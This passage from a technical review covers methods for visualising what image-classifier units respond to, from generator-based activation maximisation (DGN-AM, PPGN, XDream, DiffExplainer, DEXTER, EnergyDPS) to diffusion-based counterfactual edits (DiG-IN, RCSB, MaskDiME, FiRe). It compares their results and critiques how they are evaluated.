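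This training doesn't guarantee that an arbitrary code produces a natural-looking picture. Nguyen and colleagues therefore clipped every number in the code to between 0 and 3 standard deviations of its values on real photographs. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 never outputs negative values. They report that clipping substantially improved the images.

They also tried generators for other layers, but fc6 gave the best images. Codes from convolutional layers usually gave repeated fragments of objects, although these codes allow better reconstructions of real photographs. They think this is because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small patch, so an optimiser building a code from scratch has to adjust the patches separately, with no control over how many robins appear in the whole picture. A number in a fully connected layer draws on the whole image and can represent how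 many objects there are and where. Convolutional codes are also larger, which may make the search harder.

Image quality fell as the design of the classifier under test became less like CaffeNet's. It was lower for GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, and lower still for ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 was more accurate than GoogLeNet. A network with nearly the same design as CaffeNet gave clear images even though it had learned to classify places instead of objects. The drop in quality may come from the difference in design, or from gradients weakening as they pass through deeper networks. An unclear image from a ResNet is therefore poor evidence that the unit doesn't respond to a specific feature.

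Nguyen and colleagues chose settings such as $\lambda$ and the learning rate according to which images looked best, and they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was. A clear image is therefore not evidence of a strong response, and the unit's activation should always accompany the image. A separate test with altered training images gives some evidence that the generated images reflect the classifier as well as the generator.

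The choice between a class score and a probability also matters here. Images that maximised the scores for "Indian elephant" and "African elephant" were almost indistinguishable. Preliminary searches that maximised the probability, which also depends on the other class's score, gave distinct patterns. The score is the better target for finding what the network responds to in a class, while the probability is better for finding what separates that class from similar ones.

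### A learned prior on the codes

DGN-AM often converges to the same kind of image from different starting codes. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it drew close-ups against a green background. These resembled the nine training photographs with the highest activation, but the class as a whole is much more varied. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, changed the search to address this. Each step of their method, PPGN, has three parts:

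$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(y_t) - y_t\big) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_y \log p(c\,|\,G(y_t)) + \epsilon_3\,n_t$$

$R$ is a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from codes. The difference $R(y)-y$ points from an unusual code towards more common ones, and it is approximately proportional to the gradient of $\log p(y)$ when the autoencoder is trained with small noise. The second part raises the probability of class $c$, and the third adds a random vector $n_t$ so that the search keeps moving. For a hidden unit, the unit's activation replaces the log-probability of the class. DGN-AM replaces the first part with a step that shrinks the code towards zero, and it adds no noise.

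A separate seven-layer autoencoder for $R$ hardly improved the images. The successful version reuses networks that DGN-AM already has. The generator produces an image from the code, and CaffeNet converts that image back into a code. The researchers then applied PPGN to a unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that earlier work had identified as a face detector. The resulting images included human faces, dog faces, the windows of a house, and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. The label "face detector" is therefore less exact than a single image of a face would have suggested.

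The images show what kinds of input can excite the unit, but the share of them that show dogs, for example, does not estimate how often dogs excite it. In an exact sampler of this type, a gradient step of size 1 requires random noise with a variance of 2. The best-looking version of PPGN used $\epsilon_2 = 1$ and $\epsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$, so it added almost no noise and was closer to an optimiser than to a sampler.

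### Evolving images without gradients

DGN-AM and PPGN need gradients, so they require access to the classifier's weights. Neuroscientists cannot obtain gradients from a living brain, so in 2019 Ponce, Xiao and colleagues combined an fc6 generator with a genetic algorithm to evolve images for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. An electrode recorded the spikes that each image produced, and the algorithm used the spike counts to choose codes for the next generation. The search found images that strongly excited neurons in both the primary visual cortex and the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of processing.

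According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021), the input space of such a generator also includes many combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures that do not resemble any particular object. These are useful for probing a unit that responds to part of an object or to a texture.

In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the method on units in artificial networks, where they could compare the results with more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Each search started from random codes and produced 10,000 images over 500 generations of 20.

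For CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit, the highest response to 10,000 random photographs was 30.67, and the highest response to any photograph in the collection was 40.55. The evolved image reached 72.42. Most of the rise came in the first 300 generations.

Xiao and Kreiman repeated the test on 100 units in each of four layers of CaffeNet, five deeper networks and a network trained on places. The evolved images typically excited units more than the best photograph did, except in the early layers of two Inception networks. Judged by activation, the method does not depend on a close match between generator and classifier. Its images can still be hard to interpret, since the algorithm selects them only for how strongly the unit responds.

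The best search algorithm depended on the layer and on noise. Without noise, the genetic algorithm did best in CaffeNet's early layers, while two methods that estimate the gradient from small changes to the code did better in the late layers. The researchers then added random variation like that of real neurons, assuming about 20 spikes for a good image. With this noise, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as both alternatives in every layer tested, although in CaffeNet's output layer its images were not significantly better than random photographs.

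For a classifier that is available only through queries, these results suggest starting with natural evolution strategies, one of the gradient-estimating methods. Such a classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image, and its outputs are the only accessible units. The search also needs a score for the chosen class on every image. If a service returns only its five most likely labels, most random codes will produce images with no score for that class, so the search should start from images that already put the class on the list. A limit on the number of queries may rule the method out, since it takes 10,000 images to produce a picture for just one unit.

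### Optimising a soft prompt

A text-to-image model offers another place to search. Its text encoder first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a vector from a fixed table. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimise one or more of these vectors directly. The result is a soft prompt, whose vectors can lie anywhere between or beyond the entries in the table and so need not correspond to any word. If $t$ is the prompt and $z$ the starting noise, the search looks for

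$$t^* = \arg\max_t\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[a(G(z,t))\big]$$

Each update to the prompt uses new starting noise, because a prompt optimized with fixed noise would adapt to that one array and lose its ability to produce varied images. DiffExplainer uses a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps, which keeps the gradient computation manageable. The prompt can also start with fixed words, such as "A texture of" or "A shape of", to direct the search towards textures or shapes that raise the unit's activation.

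For CaffeNet's "bee" class, the method generated flowers without a bee, whereas DGN-AM generated bees. The method also generated the US flag for "flagpole", and dogs, snow and trees without a sled for "dog sled". Pennisi and colleagues argue that DGN-AM hides such associations because its generator is limited to the kinds of images in its training data. The "bee" result is good evidence that flowers alone can raise the "bee" output, but it doesn't show that bees matter less, because a search may stop at the first good solution. Pennisi and colleagues also acknowledge that some starting seeds lead to poor solutions and unclear images. Comparing the output for bees with and without flowers would show how much each contributes.

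Pennisi and colleagues also automated the search for such associations. For each of 90 ImageNet classes, they took the five most important units in the layer before the output and generated ten images per unit, maximising the unit and the class together. A segmentation model then measured how much of each image the named object occupied. If the average share was small, the program labelled the unit spurious. For animals and other animate classes, it agreed with existing human labels more than 80% of the time when humans had labelled all five units spurious or none of them. For classes where humans had labelled only some of the units spurious, agreement was about 50%, no better than chance. Pennisi and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the human labels. But maximising the class as well can change what the images show. When Zhou and colleagues held a feature's activation roughly constant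 while strengthening a second objective, the content of the images changed markedly.

### DEXTER and readable prompts

A soft prompt cannot be read, so a person still has to interpret its images. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the search to real words. The difficulty is that words are discrete: there is no small step from "house" to "patio" along which to follow a gradient. DEXTER gets round this by adjusting a vector that influences a language model's choice of words:

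1. The program gives BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", preceded by one adjustable vector of 768 numbers.
2. BERT scores every word in its vocabulary for each gap. A technique called Gumbel-softmax selects one word per gap while still allowing gradients through.
3. Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence, and the classifier processes the image.
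4. The gradient passes back through all these networks and changes the adjustable vector.

The gradient is very weak by the time it reaches the vector. DEXTER therefore records which word in each gap has gone with the best average response so far, and gives BERT an extra reward for predicting it. This extra reward, whose gradient takes a shorter route to the vector, turned out to be essential.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on an ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its input. They chose 15 classes for which people had labelled all five of the most important units spurious, and 15 for which people had labelled all five core, meaning that the units respond to the object itself. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images from each prompt. The "activation score" is the number of these images that the classifier assigned to the target class,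 not the value of a unit.

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.06 | 86.40 | 64.73 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 | 59.87 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.20 | 47.66 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |
| DEXTER without the extra reward | 15.53 | 8.13 | 11.83 |

About 93% of DEXTER's gain over the bare class name came from the spurious classes. This is plausible because a prompt that names only the object may leave out surroundings that the classifier relies on. Scores varied widely between classes, though. If the two sets of spurious scores were independent, the 20-point difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors. Both prompts covered the same 15 classes, so a class-by-class comparison could be more sensitive.

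The comparison used captions, which lose anything in the vectors that words cannot express, so DiffExplainer's low score is not a fair measure of soft prompts. In a separate study, 100 online participants more often matched DEXTER's images to the classifier's focus by meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, colour or texture.

A high score can also be uninformative. In one run for the class "patio", DEXTER's best word moved from "house" to "courtyard" to "terrace" and finally to "patio", so the prompt that best produced patios was just the name of the class. Words that name something other than the class are more interesting.

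DEXTER can also caption its images and have a language model write a report on what the classifier relies on. To check these reports, Carnemolla and colleagues took the most prominent visual cue from each and added it to the bare class name. The mean score rose from 64.73 to 81.06. Scores rose for 20 of the 30 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. The score for "hockey puck" rose from 0 to 79. Adding people in dark clothing to "rifle" lowered its score by 17 points, so that cue was probably wrong.

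Readable prompts seem to work less well for hidden features. Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on one sparse-autoencoder feature and reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. One feature is little evidence, but the result fits the limit they derived for searches that vary only the prompt.

### EnergyDPS: guiding each denoising step

The diffusion sampler that Zhou and colleagues built, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt. It aims to sample from the tilted distribution of natural images, and it does so by adding a small correction to each denoising step. If $x_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, one step goes as follows:

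1. As in ordinary sampling, the predicted noise gives an estimate of the finished image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

2. The sampler takes its ordinary step to a slightly less noisy image, $x'_{t-1}$.
3. The vision network processes $\hat{x}_0$ and returns the unit's value, $s(\hat{x}_0)$.
4. Backpropagation finds how each pixel of $x_t$ affects that value, and the sampler adds the result:

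$$x_{t-1} = x'_{t-1} + \zeta_t\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_t}\, s(\hat{x}_0)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the tilt and $\zeta_t$ is a step size. Using $\hat{x}_0$ avoids giving the vision network a heavily noised image unlike anything in its training.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the sampler would draw from the tilted distribution exactly if the correction were the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta s(x_0)}\,|\,x_t]$, where the expectation is an average over all the finished images that $x_t$ could still become. EnergyDPS instead uses the response to a single estimate, which is roughly the average of those images. Early in sampling, half of the possible images might have a face on the left and half on the right. Their average has two faint faces, which may not excite a face unit, even though each possible image would. The approximation is therefore likely to be worst when the sampler is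 determining the composition. The program also departs from the exact tilt by switching off the correction whenever the response exceeds a preset cap.

#### The DINOv3 study

The main test used DINOv3, a general vision network that learns without class labels. Zhou and colleagues extracted features from one of its middle layers with a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, and picked 100 at random. They compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and with MACO, which optimises an image directly. They tuned all three methods to reach similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5, so that none could produce clearer images just by activating the features less.

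Four people and two AI models rated the images. For each combination of feature and method, they saw four images without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and scored how clearly it showed, from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear).

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
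| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The published mean human scores are 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The individual scores in the table average 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79 instead, but EnergyDPS comes first either way. All four raters put EnergyDPS first, though its lead over MACO was 0.13 points for the first rater and 2.55 for the third. With so few raters, its mean lead of about one point is a rough estimate.

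Part of EnergyDPS's lead over DiffExplainer may come from its generator. EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the dataset that Zhou and colleagues also used to train the transcoder, while DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion 1.5. When Zhou and colleagues gave EnergyDPS a generator trained only on faces, one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, though a second hardly changed.

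### Units that respond to more than one thing

One image per unit is enough only if the unit responds to one kind of thing. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) gives the example of a visual cortex neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Artificial neurons can respond to equally varied things. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 rated sets of four EnergyDPS images for 100 neurons and 100 transcoder features, and scored 74% of the features but only 28% of the neurons above 2.5.

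A search for the maximum hides such mixtures. Suppose that images of kinds A and B are equally common, and that a unit's activation is 10 for every A and 9 for every B. A perfect maximiser always returns A. Under the tilted distribution, the odds of A against B are $e^{\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, 27% of samples are of kind B. With $\beta = 5$, only 0.7% are, and a researcher would probably never see one. Even with $\beta = 1$, a set of four samples will contain no B about 29% of the time, compared with 4% for a set of ten.

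Zhou and colleagues show a feature whose generated images change with activation strength. At low activations, the images contained green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. At high activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball in varied surroundings. Generating images at several strengths revealed both patterns.

Fragmentary images can also result from variety in the training photographs. DGN-AM's images showed some objects whole, such as table lamps, but put a school bus at the edge of the picture and reduced some dogs to patches of fur. Nguyen and colleagues found that only 2% of the school bus photographs in the training set showed the bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps. They moved the standard views of five such classes into new classes and trained a new network. The images for the new classes' units showed whole buses and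 standing dogs. The earlier fragments were therefore probably due to the mixture of views each unit had learned, not to a failure of the search.

DGN-AM often converges to the same kind of image, so different random starting codes may not be enough to find every kind that excites a unit. A better option is to start from several photographs that excite the unit, using CaffeNet to turn them into fc6 codes. Searching for two units at once sometimes helps too. When DGN-AM maximised "American lobster" and "candles" together, it generated a scene of people eating lobster from a plate, which the search for lobster alone had not produced.

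### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on access to the classifier and on whether the unit is likely to match a word. Zhou and colleagues measured the times and memory use for DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS on one H100 graphics card.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGN-AM | Gradients | One gradient search per image | A quick picture of a unit in a network like CaffeNet |
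| PPGN | Gradients | 200 steps per run in the main test of variety | Several kinds of image for one unit |
| XDream | Responses only | 10,000 images per unit | Classifiers open only to queries |
| DiffExplainer | Gradients | 217 seconds, 26 GiB | Textures, shapes and surroundings that affect a class |
| DEXTER | Gradients | About 10 minutes per class | Finding words to test for a class output |
| EnergyDPS | Gradients | 96 seconds per image, 14 GiB | Hidden features that have no obvious name |

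Once DiffExplainer or DEXTER has found a prompt, each further image takes no longer than ordinary generation. EnergyDPS has to guide every image separately, so four images for each of 100 features take about 10.7 hours. Searching ImageNet for the photographs that most excite a feature took 4,252 seconds, but a single pass can rank the photographs for every unit in the network, so for 100 features the search takes about 43 seconds per feature.

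## Editing real photographs until a prediction or a unit changes

To investigate why a classifier gave a particular photograph its label, a researcher can alter the photograph until the prediction or a chosen unit's activation changes. The altered photograph is called a counterfactual edit. For example, if the classifier's label changes from "wallaby" to "wombat" when the animal's ears are shortened, ear length probably matters. Activation maximisation does not explain the label of a particular photograph, because it builds an image from scratch.

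### Why adversarial examples don't count

Augustin and colleagues make three demands of a counterfactual edit. The classifier must assign the edited image to the target class, the image must look realistic, and little else may change. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, write the same demands as an optimisation problem:

$$x_1 = \arg\min_{x'} d(x', x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y_1 \;\text{ and }\; q_{y_1}(x') \ge \varepsilon$$

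Here $x_0$ is the photograph, $d$ is a distance between images, $f$ gives the predicted class, and $q_{y_1}(x')$ is the probability density of the image among real images of the target class $y_1$. Without the last condition, the solution is an adversarial example, a photograph whose predicted class flips because of a change people usually cannot see.

Tiny changes can have this effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a class score in ResNet-50 has an average slope of 0.01 for each of its 150,528 input values, which range from 0 to 1. Moving every value by one brightness level, or 1/255, in whichever direction raises the score adds about 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9 to the score if it is roughly linear. That multiplies the odds of this class against any class with an unchanged score by more than 360.

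A search for a counterfactual edit can end in the same place. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, point out that too much emphasis on similarity can yield adversarial examples, because natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. A common solution is to search a generator's codes instead:

$$\min_{z'} \; L_{\text{class}}\big(f(G(z')), y_1\big) + \lambda\, d\big(G(z'), G(z)\big)$$

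where $z$ is the code found for the photograph by an encoder or by inversion. The generator now takes the place of the realism condition. The distance in this formula starts from the reconstruction $G(z)$, not from the photograph itself.

DVCE, an earlier method by some of the DiG-IN researchers, adds some noise to the photograph, then uses a diffusion model to denoise it while the classifier's gradient steers the image towards the target class. Following an ordinary classifier's gradient often produces invisible changes, so DVCE also uses a robust classifier, one trained to resist small changes to its input. As Sevellec and colleagues describe it, when the two gradients point in different directions, DVCE projects the robust one onto a cone around the gradient of the classifier under test. The edit therefore depends partly on the robust classifier. DVCE also needs a diffusion model and a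 robust classifier for each dataset.

### How DiG-IN edits a photograph

DiG-IN does without the robust classifier and uses Stable Diffusion for every dataset. To turn a photograph $\hat{x}$ into class $y$, it works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in a sentence that includes the class name, such as "an image of a koala hanging on a tree".
2. Null-text inversion finds inputs that reproduce the photograph. It runs the sampler in reverse to get starting noise, which often isn't accurate enough. It then adjusts the encoding of the empty prompt, which Stable Diffusion uses alongside the real prompt, separately for each denoising step.
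3. The program replaces the class name in the caption with the target class. It reuses the cross-attention maps from the reconstruction, which record where each word affected the image, to preserve the composition.
4. The maps for the original class name show roughly where the object is. A segmentation model turns five points from this area into a mask $S$, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 on the background.
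5. Over 20 steps, an optimiser adjusts the starting noise and both sets of prompt encodings to maximise

$$\log p(y\,|\,x) - w_1\,\|(1-S)\odot(x-\hat{x})\|^2 - w_2\,\|(1-S')\odot(z_0-E(\hat{x}))\|^2$$

The edited image is $x$, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the image pixel by pixel. The last term applies the same penalty to the autoencoder's smaller grid, where $z_0$ is the edited grid, $E(\hat{x})$ is the encoded photograph and $S'$ is a smaller mask.

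The third step alone is often not enough. Changing "head cabbage" to "cauliflower" in one caption produced an image that the classifier labelled a cauliflower with a confidence of only 0.02. Optimisation raised this to 0.99, which added 3.9 to the first term of the objective. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 would add only 0.009, so once the prediction has changed, restoring the background improves the objective more than raising the confidence further.

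Stable Diffusion makes invisible changes less likely but doesn't rule them out, so the program also averages the loss over randomly cropped copies of the image with a little noise added. In the example Augustin and colleagues show, this concentrates the gradient on the bird instead of scattering it over the picture.

The penalty covers only the background, so the object's shape, colour and texture can all change together. This lets DiG-IN turn a church into a mosque, but it weakens the constraint that keeps edits small. The edit shows one set of changes that is sufficient for the new prediction, but not which of those changes were necessary.

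#### The comparison with DVCE

Augustin and colleagues compared the two methods on 30 randomly selected edits between similar ImageNet classes. Thirty unpaid volunteers each judged between one and 30 pairs of edited images, without knowing which method had made each image.

| Judgement | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
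| Changes mainly the object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Is the better of the two | 18.1% | 59.5% |

In the remaining 22.5% of cases, the volunteers rated the two edits as equally good. The advantage in realism is large, but the study left out every case in which either method failed to reach a confidence of 0.8 in the target class. It therefore compares the appearance of successful edits and does not measure how often each method succeeds. The volunteers also did not have to predict the classifier's behaviour from the edits, unlike participants in the Tübingen studies of synthetic images.

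#### Editing mistakes into correct answers

DiG-IN can also start from a photograph that the classifier gets wrong and change it until the prediction matches the label. For a classifier with 90.05% accuracy on ImageNet, these edits suggested that most of its apparent errors came from wrong labels or from photographs containing several objects.

A second case involved a "zero-shot" classifier built on CLIP, a model that links images with text. The classifier picks the class whose name best matches the image, and it mislabelled 14% of ImageNet's viaduct photographs as "steel arch bridge". Edits that corrected the prediction changed the shape of the arches, so the classifier seems to separate the two classes by shape, even when the bridge is plainly made of stone.

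### Keeping the object and changing a unit

For a hidden unit, DiG-IN replaces the log-probability with the unit's value and reverses the mask, so the penalty discourages changes to the object but lets the background change. For the "fiddler crab" unit already linked to sand, raising its value made the sandy background of a crab photograph more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed a lot. A "prairie chicken" unit responded to dry grass in the same way.

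This is close to comparing a lawn mower on grass and on tarmac, because the same crab appears with more and less sand. But other parts of the background can change too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sand. The optimiser also selected the background for its effect on the unit, so a researcher who wants to know how much sand matters in general should add sand to other photographs without using the classifier to guide the edits.

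Editing an image of a different class gives more direct evidence that a background cue can produce a prediction. Augustin and colleagues took images of a fireboat and an alligator and maximised a combination of units that contributes to the "great white shark" score. The surface of the water changed and the classifier predicted a shark, although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark appeared.

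They also measured how much of the activation in the edited images came from outside the object. The share was 77% to 86% for four units labelled spurious and 31% to 50% for four labelled core. The procedure inflates these shares because it protects the object, which pushes the optimiser to excite even core units through the background. The difference between the groups is more informative than either range, but eight units are a small sample.

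#### Images of a unit from scratch

DiG-IN can also maximise a unit's activation without editing a photograph. A vision-language model lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the unit most, and Stable Diffusion generates eight images of each object. The search starts from the prompt whose images activate the unit most on average.

Four units in one ImageNet classifier responded to water, but the optimised images showed a different kind of water for each unit, and each kind strongly excited only that unit. For two of the units, images from the prompt "a photograph of a water" produced much weaker responses than the best training photographs, while the optimised images produced stronger ones. Like other searches for a maximum, the method finds only one kind of image per unit.

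### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Another use of DiG-IN is to find images that one classifier confidently assigns to a class and another does not. For classifiers $f$ and $g$ and a class $y$, the program maximises

$$p_f(y\,|\,x) - p_g(y\,|\,x)$$

The search starts from a generated image of the class instead of a photograph. It tends to produce unusual images, because two good classifiers usually agree on typical ones. When Augustin and colleagues compared a robust classifier with an ordinary one, the objects kept their shapes but took on smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. This fits earlier evidence that robust classifiers rely more on shape.

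The comparison between zero-shot CLIP and a classifier trained on ImageNet found four mistakes that follow from the wording of class names:

- CLIP labelled waffles "waffle iron".
- It labelled stone arch bridges "steel arch bridge".
- It labelled a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon".
- It labelled pictures combining a bar with outer space "space bar", which in ImageNet means the key on a keyboard.

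Replacing the second classifier with one of a different design led to the same kinds of error, so they probably come from CLIP.

Augustin and colleagues then looked for real examples in LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, using searches such as "an image of a waffle". Real images reproduced all four errors, with many examples for the bridges and spoons but only a few for "space bar". The ImageNet classifier also labelled some kinds of waffle "waffle iron" with high confidence, so that mistake is not entirely specific to CLIP.

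The search tool ranks images with CLIP, so it may favour pictures on which CLIP responds strongly to the words. The results therefore show that the errors occur on real images, but not how common they are. For the bridges, the 14% error rate on labelled viaduct photographs does measure this.

### Smaller and faster edits

Recent work has focused on limiting edits to part of the image and finding them with less computation. Much of it builds on DiME, a 2022 method that, like DVCE, denoises a partly noised photograph under the classifier's guidance. At every step, DiME runs the rest of the denoising process to give the classifier a clean image, so its running time grows with the square of the number of steps.

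#### Restricting the region

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows why scattered edits are hard to interpret. When an earlier method turned a jay into a bulbul, another bird, it changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these changes could have caused the new prediction.

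The RCSB method changes only a chosen region of a photograph and keeps every other pixel identical. A model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures redraws the region, guided by the classifier's gradient. The user can mark the region by hand, or the program can select the grid cells that matter most to the prediction. Changing either the paws or the snout of one cat was enough to change the classifier's label to "tiger". In another photograph, turning one of two cucumbers into a zucchini changed the label for the whole image.

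A fixed region can fit poorly when the object's shape has to change. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the region at every step from the pixels with the largest classifier gradients, typically the top 5% or 10%. It also replaces DiME's repeated denoising with a single estimate of the clean image, as EnergyDPS does. This makes it more than 30 times faster than DiME.

The shortcut works only with the masks. On a task that adds or removes smiles, the single estimate with weak guidance changed 55.2% of predictions. Stronger guidance changed all of them but damaged the pictures. Adding the masks reduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 15.94 to 0.71. FID measures how much a set of images differs statistically from a reference set.

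*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image at a single noise level instead of gradually removing the noise. At each of up to 15 updates, a separate network predicts the clean image in one step, and the search stops when the target probability reaches 0.85. FiRe takes 6.37 minutes to make 1,000 face edits, about a third of MaskDiME's time. However, each dataset needs a new predictor, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours to train on four graphics cards.

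The noise level controls how much an edit can change. At 0.2, only 87.3% of smile edits changed the prediction. Levels of 0.4 and 0.8 both reached 99.9%, but FID worsened from 1.98 at 0.4 to 12.6 at 0.8. At 0.4, FiRe also had a better FID than MaskDiME (1.98 versus 2.51) and changed fewer facial attributes on average (1.22 versus 1.41).

#### Results on ImageNet

No shared benchmark covers all these methods, but several papers use the same pairs of ImageNet classes. The comparison by Guo and colleagues combines their own results with published ones. Similarity measures how closely a separate network's representations of the original and edited images agree, with a maximum of 1. ACE, the first method in the table, makes an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to turn it into a realistic one.

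| Method | Zebra–sorrel: flipped | FID | Similarity | Persian–Egyptian cat: flipped | FID | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE ($\ell_1$ version) | 47.0% | 84.5 | 0.92 | 85.0% | 93.6 | 0.85 |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 33.1 | 0.62 | 98.5% | 46.6 | 0.59 |
| RCSB | 94.7% | 8.0 | 0.88 | 100% | 23.0 | 0.87 |
| MaskDiME | 99.7% | 32.5 | 0.94 | 100% | 36.2 | 0.87 |

RCSB and MaskDiME succeed far more often than DVCE at turning zebras into sorrels, a type of horse, and vice versa. MaskDiME's edits stay at least as close to the original images as RCSB's, but its FID is worse. The comparison does not include DiG-IN. DVCE's success rate is 57.8%, so a study that left out failed edits would omit about 42% of DVCE's attempts.

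These measures have a serious weakness, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge. FID can look good simply because much of the image is unchanged. When Sobieski and colleagues replaced RCSB's selected regions with random shapes covering 10% to 20% of the image, FID improved on all three pairs of classes, including from 8.0 to 6.7 for zebras and sorrels and from 23.0 to 12.4 for the cats. They explain that the random shapes often missed the important pixels, so the method left much of the region unchanged.

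Editing the random regions still changed between 87.6% and 96.9% of predictions. A guided generator can find a change that flips the prediction almost anywhere in an image, so a flipped prediction is weak evidence that the edited region mattered in the original photograph. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, likewise argue that the field focuses too narrowly on image quality and small changes, and neglects whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier.

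#### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction that moves one distribution of images towards another. LeapFactual applies it to an autoencoder's codes. It moves a photograph's code towards random noise conditioned on the original class, which removes information about that class, and then back conditioned on the target class. It needs the classifier's predictions but not its gradients, so it also works when people supply the labels.

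CounterFlow changes an image's pixels directly to move it from one class to the other, without noise or an autoencoder. It learns from pairs of similar training images that the classifier assigns to different classes. Its published tests cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

These methods can be designed for goals that conflict with testing a classifier. Cao and colleagues object that stopping a search just past the classifier's boundary may produce a "6" without the key features of a real 6. They prefer edits that people would also place in the target class. Such edits make better training images, but the unconvincing "6" exposes the classifier's mistake. CounterFlow has a related problem because its training pairs teach the network every typical difference between two classes, including those the classifier may ignore.

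*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model, so that users can switch named concepts on and off. This can explain the combined model, but it can't be used to test a separate classifier whose weights are already fixed.

### Does a real starting image limit the generator's influence?

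When an edit starts from a real photograph, details such as the lighting, the setting and the object's position come from the photograph rather than the generator. The generator still influences the part that changes, and inversion can alter the rest.

Inversion is the easier problem to measure. Let $\hat{x}$ be the photograph, $\tilde{x}$ its reconstruction and $x$ the edited image. The total change in a unit's value $a$ is then

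$$a(x)-a(\hat{x}) = \big[a(x)-a(\tilde{x})\big] + \big[a(\tilde{x})-a(\hat{x})\big]$$

If a unit has a value of 6 for the photograph, 4.5 for the reconstruction and 3 for the edit, the difference between the photograph and the reconstruction accounts for half of the edit's apparent effect. Augustin and colleagues describe their reconstructions as close but do not report this difference. A reconstruction that looks perfect to a person can still change the unit's value, because Stable Diffusion's autoencoder discards fine detail that a classifier may use. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also warns that relying on pretrained decoders can make the result diverge from the input image.

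Methods such as RCSB and FiRe avoid this error outside a mask by copying the original pixels there. This also keeps some of the generator's mistakes out of the classifier's input. In one photograph of a snake, Sobieski and colleagues limited the edit to the animal because diffusion models often draw hands badly. But the generator still determines what the new snake looks like inside the mask.

The generator's representation of the target class is harder to separate from the classifier's. DiG-IN puts the new class name in the prompt before it uses the classifier, so the first version of a wombat reflects how Stable Diffusion depicts wombats. If the classifier already labels that version a wombat, the edit reveals little about what the classifier requires. Stable Diffusion did not associate the word "Clumber" with a breed of dog, so the new prompt turned the animal into a person. Optimisation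 restored the background but could not produce the right dog. A researcher could mistake this failure of Stable Diffusion for a failure of the classifier to recognise Clumber spaniels.

Some evidence suggests that the classifier also shapes the result. Augustin and colleagues made the same edits with four ImageNet classifiers, and the choice of classifier sometimes changed the picture considerably. The photograph and generator stayed the same, so the differences between the pictures come from the classifiers' guidance. Features shared by all four pictures could come from either the classifiers or the generator.

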